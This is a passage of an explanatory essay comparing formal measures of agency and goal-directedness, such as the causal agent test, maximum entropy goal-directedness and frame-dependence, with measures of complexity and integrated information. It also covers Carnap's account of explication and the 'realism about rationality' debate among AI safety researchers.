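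The thermostat fails this test. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps switching it on in the cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so Kenton and colleagues classify the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. Similarly, for most AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, they classify the training process as an agent but usually not the finished policy. Whether a system counts as an agent depends on where we draw its boundary and whether it gets a chance to learn about the change.

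The method provably recovers the correct decisions and goals under five assumptions. One is that agents always respond optimally to the experimenter's changes, so the proof does not cover the imperfect agents that people usually deal with.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, but he and his colleagues later criticized its use of special variables for rules. They show that the same mouse counts as an agent if the model includes these variables but not if it omits them. Their alternative, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), needs only an ordinary causal model and gives a number instead of a yes or no.

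MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random. For each level of success at the goal, it considers the most random behaviour that reaches this level. For a single decision $d$ after an observation $s$, this behaviour has the form

$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta E[U\mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta E[U\mid d',s]}}$$

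where $U$ is the utility and $\beta$ sets how strictly the system pursues it. At $\beta=0$ all options are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the best option becomes certain. MEG uses the value of $\beta$ that best predicts the actual policy $\pi$:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\, E_\pi\Big[\log \pi_\beta(d\mid s) - \log\tfrac{1}{n}\Big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of options. For several decisions, the terms add up.

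In their simplest example, a mouse smells whether cheese is on its left or right and then moves. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so its MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for two options. These values use natural logarithms, so 0.69 equals 1 bit. The thermostat's problem has the same form, so a working thermostat has a MEG of 0.69 per hour with respect to comfort, and a stuck one has a MEG of zero.

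Rescaling the utility function does not change MEG, because $\beta$ adjusts to compensate. MEG is zero for any goal that the system cannot affect. The thermostat with crossed wires scores 0.69, as high as the working one, because MEG measures how unlikely a result is to be accidental, whether the result is good or bad. MacDermott and colleagues mention that adding a minus sign for results worse than chance would distinguish the two thermostats.

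They also proved that if a system affects a later variable only through an intermediate one, it is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate one. A thermostat that affects people's moods only through their comfort, for example, scores at least as high for comfort as for mood. So we don't have to look far into the future to find evidence of a long-term goal.

Their experiments used CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. MEG fell towards zero as the agent moved randomly more often. When one move in ten was random, MEG was 2.4 measured against the environment's own rewards, but 26.1 when a small neural network searched for the utility function that best explained the behaviour. The same agent can therefore seem far more goal-directed when the goal is not specified in advance.

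Another experiment enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. MEG for the environment's rewards fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies did well and success was therefore weaker evidence that a policy was pursuing the goal. When the utility function was not specified, MEG stayed between about 32 and 35. The best policy headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked as if it was pursuing a smaller, harder target.

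MEG also depends heavily on which variables we consider. If we measure it with respect to the heater setting instead of comfort, the stuck thermostat scores 0.69, because a preference for "on" predicts its behaviour perfectly. The working thermostat scores zero, because it switches the heater on half the time. This reverses their ranking, although both thermostats behave as before. MacDermott and colleagues note that, with flexible enough utility functions, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. They conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes would tell us little.

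In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt, who also co-wrote the MEG paper, and a different group of colleagues tested how fully language models use their abilities to pursue a goal they have been given. They estimated each model's abilities from subtasks and compared them with its performance on the whole task. Most of the models did not use their abilities fully. Because the tester supplies the goal, this method avoids guessing a hidden one, but it would not reveal goals that a model had acquired by itself.

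### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no measure of agency can avoid such choices. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that each of these four properties depends on a prior commitment, and call the set of commitments a reference frame.

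When a person holds a stick, we can count the stick as part of the agent or leave it out. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables we put in the causal model, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. A utility function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. A fixed rule that turns readings into settings is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

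*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) states a similar view in its title. Abel and colleagues' argument is persuasive about existing measures, and the thermostat example supports it. But they present it as philosophy and leave a mathematical definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work.

A quantity that depends on a frame can still be useful. Speed depends on a frame, but physics has a formula for converting it between frames. Agency has no such formula, so two researchers with different frames cannot translate their results. Thermodynamic depth similarly has no rule for comparing different choices of states. Abel and colleagues also call the commitments arbitrary, which seems too strong. A safety researcher worried that a system might adapt to new circumstances has good reason to prefer a causal test to a record of past behaviour. Abel and colleagues themselves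 suggest that predictive or explanatory power could guide the choice of frame.

### The thermostat's verdicts

In the table, "definition" marks a verdict that follows from applying a definition to the thermostats. The other verdicts come from the named source. Five of the ten hours are cold.

| Measure | Working thermostat | Stuck thermostat | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's count, ten hours, random baseline | 10 bits | 0.68 bits | definition |
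| Flint's optimizing system | yes, with room and heater | yes, but less robust | definition |
| Garrabrant's least disturbance | infinite | 0 | definition |
| Universal intelligence | close to the maximum on some computers | close to the maximum on some computers | Leike and Hutter's theorem, applied |
| Agent or device, informally | on the knife edge | no verdict given | Orseau and colleagues |
| Agent or device, comfort the only goal, ten hours | 0.77 probability of an agent | 0.01 | definition |
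| Causal definition, thermostat alone | not an agent | not an agent | Kenton and colleagues for the working one, definition for the stuck one |
| Causal definition, with its designers | an agent | depends on why it is stuck | Kenton and colleagues for the working one, definition for the stuck one |
| MEG for comfort, per hour | 0.69 | 0 | definition |
| MEG for the heater setting, per hour | 0 | 0.69 | definition |
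| Frame-dependence | depends on the frame | depends on the frame | Abel and colleagues |

### Proved relations, conflicts and gaps

Few of these measures have a proved connection to one another. Wentworth's bits equal expected utility up to a constant, and the six conditions from 2023 also lead to expected utility. Unlike the theorem about logical depth and sophistication, neither result links two independent ideas.

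The formulas for MEG and Garrabrant's measure imply a closer link when a system makes a single choice between options with certain outcomes and the baseline treats all options as equally likely. If we exchange the two distributions in Garrabrant's relative entropy, his measure equals MEG whenever the system does better than chance. Both then take the most random behaviour that does as well as the system and measure how far it is from uniform. A thermostat that is right 80% of the time would score 0.28 bits on both, and a perfect one would score 1 bit. With the distributions in their original order, Garrabrant's measure would give these thermostats 0.32 bits and infinity.

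These measures can conflict. Yudkowsky's measure gives the thermostat with crossed wires the lowest possible score for comfort, while MEG gives it the highest. Yudkowsky's measure also assigns 30 bits to a lucky run of 30 heads if heads were the preferred outcome, but the coins aren't an optimizing system in Flint's sense, because nothing would return them to heads after a disturbance.

The disagreement between the statistical test and the causal definition matters more for AI. Orseau and colleagues discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. The network chooses moves without looking ahead, but they say it may still strongly invite the intentional stance, because "it wants to win" is a far simpler description than a list of its weights. Under the causal definition, a trained policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent, because it would behave the same way if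 the rules changed. A regulator who wanted to restrict agents could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the network, depending on which measure they used.

No comparison seems to exist for most other pairs. Nobody appears to have tested universal intelligence against MEG, or Flint's robustness against any of the tests for agency. MacDermott and colleagues call the agent-or-device test the work most closely related to theirs, but the two groups used different grids and never scored the same behaviour. A direct comparison should take little compute, because MacDermott and colleagues ran MEG on a personal laptop and the agent-or-device test needs only a small grid and a short list of goals.

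## How researchers explain the disagreement

Researchers explain these conflicts in four main ways. Some think one measure is right and the rest are approximations or mistakes. Others think "complexity" refers to several properties. A harsher view is that most of the measures don't help answer any scientific question, so nothing could show which is right. And some researchers think a system's complexity depends on an observer's purpose, so disagreement is normal. These views can overlap, and Seth Lloyd has defended three of them.

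### One right measure

The case for effective complexity rests on how people use the word "complex". Murray Gell-Mann told Web of Stories that when people call the plot of a novel, a culture or a big conglomerate "complex", they mean that all its regularities would take a long time to describe. Gell-Mann and Lloyd make the same claim about "most scientific discourse".

They think it would take a great many concepts to capture everything people mean by complexity, and Gell-Mann calls logical depth another very important kind of complexity. He adds that an observer sometimes can't tell the two kinds apart, because something that looks complicated may come from a simple rule and an enormous calculation.

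The way people use the term "effective complexity" fits the informal idea better than the formula. If the investigator imposes no constraints, the formal effective complexity of a novel's text is probably a few dozen bits plus a constant, for the same reason as the tax code's. Few readers would accept that as the length of a description of the plot.

In 2013 the philosopher James Ladyman, with James Lambert and Karoline Wiesner, reviewed the standard measures of complexity and argued that statistical complexity best captures the qualitative notion. Its advantages are that it is zero for both constant sequences and pure noise, and that researchers can estimate it from data. They also listed qualitative conditions that they considered necessary for a complex system, but they did not give a definition, and they allowed that even all the conditions together might not be sufficient.

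Seven years later, two of the three, Wiesner and Ladyman, no longer singled out any measure as the best. They hold that no single number can adequately represent complexity and that every measure captures only an aspect of it. They now describe statistical complexity as a measure of the order a system produces and of its memory. The change is smaller than it looks, because the 2013 conditions were already qualitative.

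Integrated information theory practically requires a single correct measure, because if Φ is a basic physical property, at most one of its four definitions can be correct. The theory's developers therefore present each new version as an improvement on the last.

### One word for several properties

Lloyd sorted the measures on his 2001 list by whether they quantify how hard a thing is to describe, how hard it is to create, or how organized it is. He put entropy and Kolmogorov complexity under description, logical depth and thermodynamic depth under creation, and effective complexity and mutual information under organization. Measures in different groups quantify different properties, so they can give different results without contradicting each other.

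In his lecture slides, Shalizi also distinguishes three kinds of complexity. He measures the length of a system's description in bits, the difficulty of learning that description in samples of data, and the work of running it in operations. He considers the three largely independent.

Lloyd and Shalizi agree that "complexity" covers several properties, but they disagree about what those properties are. Lloyd's list has no heading for learning, and Shalizi's has none for organization. Lloyd counts thermodynamic depth as a measure of how hard something is to create, whereas Shalizi lists Lloyd and Pagels, who proposed it, among the people who measure description. On The Jim Rutt Show, Lloyd replaced his third group with measures that combine description and effort.

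Wiesner and Ladyman's longer list has five conditions for complexity: many elements, many interactions, disorder, feedback, and openness to the environment, which keeps a system out of equilibrium. It also includes eight possible products, such as self-organization, nested structure, adaptive behaviour and memory. A complex system meets all five conditions and has at least one of the products. By this definition, the weather that produces a snowflake is a complex system, but the snowflake is not.

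Among the classic measures, they think effective complexity measures order and logical depth combines order with history. Some features, such as feedback, have no measure of their own. To study feedback between foxes and rabbits, ecologists build it into a model and see whether the model reproduces the rise and fall of the two populations.

Wiesner and Ladyman go too far when they argue that statistical complexity always increases with order. They reason that, for a given number of causal states, it is highest when all the states are equally likely, as they are in a perfectly periodic sequence, and that disturbing the sequence generally makes them unequal. But the coin in a box that turns over with probability 0.49 is almost pure noise, and it has the same statistical complexity as the periodic sequence 0101…. Describing the measure as memory, rather than order, fits both cases.

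On The Jim Rutt Show, Lloyd also calls measures such as mutual information symptoms of complexity. A complex system will have a lot of mutual information, but so will a billion bits that are either all 0 or all 1. He describes integrated information as a more intricate form of mutual information. The identical bits don't have a lot of it, but some simple error-correcting codes do.

He suspects that "consciousness" may not refer to a single thing either. Before a hip replacement, his anaesthetist explained that separate treatments would remove sensation, awareness, memory and the perception of pain. If consciousness is a collection of processes like these, no formula for Φ could measure all of it. The example doesn't prove that consciousness lacks unity, because drugs can act on separate parts of a single process, but it shows that the idea of one word covering several properties can be applied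 beyond complexity.

This explanation works well for logical depth, which concerns time, and effective complexity, which concerns regularities. It is less satisfying for statistical complexity and excess entropy, which can rank two processes in opposite orders even though both are measured in bits and concern how a process's past relates to its future. These two do measure different properties, since statistical complexity is the memory that prediction requires and excess entropy is the information that the past provides about the future. But if every conflict between measures is taken to reveal another property, no measure can ever be wrong. People who hold this view therefore need an independent reason to reject a bad measure.

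### Numbers unconnected to anything else

Shalizi complains in *Complexity Measures* that complexity measures "are almost never related to any other variable". They therefore play no part in any theory of when or how things become complex. If nothing else depends on a measure's value, no observation can count against it, and researchers can keep proposing new ones indefinitely.

In his slides, Shalizi says that a complexity measure should be low for simple order and simple randomness, and should also have implications for other things. He quotes Lord Kelvin's remark that knowledge is meagre when you can't express it in numbers, and adds that putting numbers on the wrong things turns a meagre understanding into pseudoscience. His example is IQ testing.

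Even a good measure might not answer the questions that interest biologists. To find out whether life has grown more complex, they would have to apply the measure to fossils, which preserve little of an animal's soft tissue. Shalizi doubts that anyone could infer from fossils that immune systems exist, although they are among the most complex things in the body.

His criticism has exceptions. Bennett proved a law about how quickly logical depth can grow, and the assembly index of a molecule predicts how many peaks it produces in a mass spectrometer. Wiesner and Ladyman describe an experiment in which researchers recorded a motion-sensitive neuron in a fly, calculated the entropy of its electrical spikes, and repeated the measurement while showing the fly an image. The researchers interpreted the change in entropy as how much the image reduced the disorder of the signal.

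Shalizi makes his own exception for statistical complexity, which he and his colleagues have estimated for rat neurons and self-organizing cellular automata. His slides advise the audience to discount his papers on this measure because he has an obvious stake in it. Wiesner and Ladyman are less consistent. They call the classic measures thought experiments rather than practical tools, but they cite work that computes statistical complexity for proteins and atmospheric turbulence.

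The complaint is most convincing for formulas such as $\Delta^\alpha(1-\Delta)^\beta$, where nothing in nature seems to determine the exponents. It explains disagreement in general less well, because two measures can each have well-established connections to other quantities and still rank objects differently.

### Complexity for a purpose

Lloyd now describes effective complexity as relative to a purpose. On The Jim Rutt Show, he used the example of an *E. coli* bacterium. If we want to know how it feeds and reproduces, the important information includes thousands of chemical reactions, the channels in its membrane and much of its DNA, but not the exact motion of each molecule. Lloyd agreed when Rutt suggested that an ecologist would care about what the bacterium takes in and what eats it, but not about its internal chemistry.

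The approach works best for engineered objects, because their purposes are known. Lloyd says the effective complexity of a car is the length of its blueprints and manufacturing instructions, which include how to make an alloy that doesn't rust but not the position of each atom in it. He thinks effective complexity has a precise definition once someone has specified the setting and the purpose. In general, he advises people to use whichever measure works for them.

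Differences in observer or purpose explain why two people can apply the same measure to the same object and get different values, but not why two measures disagree when the observer and purpose stay the same. For example, the golden mean process and the even process have the same statistical complexity but different excess entropies, even with the same symbols and the same aim of predicting them. The explanation could cover this case if choosing a measure is part of choosing a purpose, since an engineer building a predictor needs to know how much memory to install. It would then no longer be separate from the view that there are several properties.

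A purpose also has to be specific enough to determine a value. Wiesner and Ladyman point out that an instruction to find the ensemble to which a rain forest belongs is too vague to follow. Referring to a purpose helps with the car because its designers have already written the description.

### Carnap on replacing vague concepts

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap's account of the purpose of formal definitions allows several definitions of the same vague concept to succeed. He called replacing a vague concept with an exact one "explication", and set out its requirements in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple. A fruitful concept appears in many general statements, either laws of nature or theorems. Simplicity matters only when the other three requirements leave a choice.

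A new concept need not closely match the one it replaces. Carnap's example is "fish", a word people once used for anything that lives in the sea and swims. Zoologists replaced that concept with a narrower one that excludes whales. The new concept departs from the old usage, but zoologists can make many more true generalizations about the animals it covers.

A vague concept can also be made exact in more than one way. Carnap thought that people who argued over the meaning of "probability" were often talking about two different things: how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and how often an event happens in the long run. He wanted a separate explication for each.

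Heat is an even clearer case. A bath of lukewarm water has a lower temperature than a cup of boiling water, but it took far more heat to warm it from freezing point. Temperature and quantity of heat therefore rank the bath and the cup in opposite orders, and no physicist concludes that one of them is mistaken. They are connected by a law,

$$Q = mc\,\Delta T$$

in which the heat $Q$ that a body absorbs is its mass times its specific heat times its rise in temperature. The law states exactly when the two rankings will differ, which is more than anyone can do for most pairs of complexity measures.

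Kolmogorov complexity is a poor explication of "complexity" by Carnap's standards, because it is highest for noise. But it is exact, and mathematicians have proved many theorems with it. It succeeds as an explication of randomness, and Shalizi notes that people have gradually come to call it "algorithmic information". Thermodynamic depth has the opposite problem, because it began with an attractive idea about history but is not exact until someone chooses the macroscopic states.

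The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that explication gives someone puzzled by an everyday concept an answer about a different one. This objection matters little for complexity, since a biologist can drop the word and keep a useful measure, but it matters much more for integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with Φ, so its proponents cannot treat Φ as a convenient replacement. A replacement for "conscious" might classify brain recordings perfectly without settling whether Aaronson's grid of logic gates has any experience.

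### Two tests for a measure

Chu (2008) is less optimistic in *Criteria for Conceptual and Operational Notions of Complexity*. He distinguishes the procedure for measuring a quantity from the understanding of what the quantity means, and argues that the procedure alone is of little use. For example, if we can measure heat $Q$ and temperature $T$, we can also calculate $r = Q^2T^{1/2}$, but nobody would learn anything from it.

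His first test is whether a measure has a well-defined experimental protocol, so that competent observers can agree on whether someone has taken a measurement correctly. Thermometers pass this test because people know that a thermometer has to reach equilibrium with its surroundings, that it should not be in bright sunshine, and that a single electron has no temperature.

Many complexity measures do badly on this test. Chu discusses Christoph Adami's physical complexity, the information that an organism's genes contain about its environment. In practice, researchers estimate it from how similar the genomes in a population are. The value then depends on the length of the genome, and dividing by the length would penalize species with a lot of variable, non-coding DNA. The measure also can't be applied to things without genomes, such as a jumbo jet. Even if a bacterium and a digital organism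 both reached the maximum, it's unclear whether they would be equally complex. Chu accepts that the measure is useful for particular questions about genomes, but not that it is a universal measure of complexity.

The second test is whether a measure captures what complexity is, or at least what researchers agree it is. We can test definitions of life against examples because biologists mostly agree about which things are alive, but agreement about complexity does not go far beyond cases like cats and screwdrivers. Some notions of complexity exclude each other. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen called a system complex if no finite formalism could model every aspect of it, so no computer simulation can be complex in his sense. Other researchers treat simulations of adaptive agents as typical complex systems.

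Chu then argues that no criterion could settle whether a measure captures complexity. Such a criterion would already have to contain the true notion of complexity, and checking that notion would require another criterion, and so on without end. He recommends keeping "complexity" as an informal word and studying well-understood substitutes, as the palaeobiologist Daniel McShea does when he counts an organism's functional parts or its levels of nesting.

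The recommendation is sensible, but the argument for it seems too broad, because it would apply equally to temperature. Physicists defined temperature successfully without first having a criterion for true temperature, and they kept the concept because it appeared in simple laws. Carnap's requirement of fruitfulness stops the regress in the same way, since we can count the laws and theorems that use a measure without knowing what complexity really is. We also don't need a complete criterion to reject a measure that ranks a screwdriver above a cat.

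### Momentum or fitness

AI safety researchers have also disagreed about whether there is an exact theory to be found, in their case a theory of intelligence. Richard Ngo raised the question in his September 2018 essay "Realism about rationality" by comparing momentum with evolutionary fitness. Momentum has a precise equation, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is just as important in biology, but no one can write a simple equation for it in terms of an organism's basic traits, because it depends on the whole organism and its environment. Realists about rationality, as Ngo used the term, think intelligence is more like momentum.

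He was sceptical because human intelligence is messy, as are the neural networks that come closest to reproducing it, and most things don't have neat formal theories. He listed several ideas that a realist would find natural, including that there is an ideal decision theory and that Kolmogorov complexity is fundamental to the theory of knowledge. If he was right, there may be no single correct formula for agency that the measures could approach.

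One critic answered that fitness is well suited to mathematics, since it means an organism's expected number of descendants and biologists routinely use it in mathematical models. Abram Demski, who worked on the theory of agency at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepted the comparison with fitness but denied that it was discouraging. Biologists have built useful theories on fitness, such as the explanation of why animals help their relatives, and he hoped for a theory of agency that would play the role of evolutionary theory.

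Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought that precision did matter. A programmer can write "x + y" without thinking about the circuits that add the numbers, because the result is almost always right. Engineers can therefore build many layers of design on top of addition. Errors in a looser theory would accumulate from one layer to the next. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page about the debate, distinguishes Ngo's doubt that a mathematical theory of rationality exists from Shah's doubt that one would help to make AI safe. It also notes that the participants don't agree on what the debate is about.

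In another reply, one person argued that a theory of agents with limited computing power would have to depend on the machine, as several complexity measures do, but did not see this as a reason to give up on mathematics.

Ngo later narrowed his claim, arguing that a concept can be useful for comparisons and still make no sense when taken to its extreme. One animal can be fitter than another, but "perfect fitness" has no clear meaning, and he thought "perfect rationality" might not either. This is a problem for theories that start with an ideal agent and then add limits, but much less of a problem for a measure that only compares real systems. He has since changed his mind and says he now holds a view very close to the realism he had criticized.

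The field has not reached agreement. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, report that AI has no unified definition of rationality, although the concept is central to it. Alex_Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes research on the theory of agency as not really mathematics or science. One reader compared it to string theory because it reasons about idealized systems that nobody can test. Altair replied that he wants a theory to make testable predictions about present and near-future systems, which is close to what Shalizi asks of a complexity measure.

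Nobody appears to have compared measures of agency directly with measures of complexity or with Φ. Lloyd compares Φ with complexity but leaves agency out, and the debate about Ngo's essay is about theories of rationality more than particular measures. Researchers could make a simple comparison by taking the small networks on which they have calculated Φ and using them as controllers in the grid worlds used to test goal-directedness.
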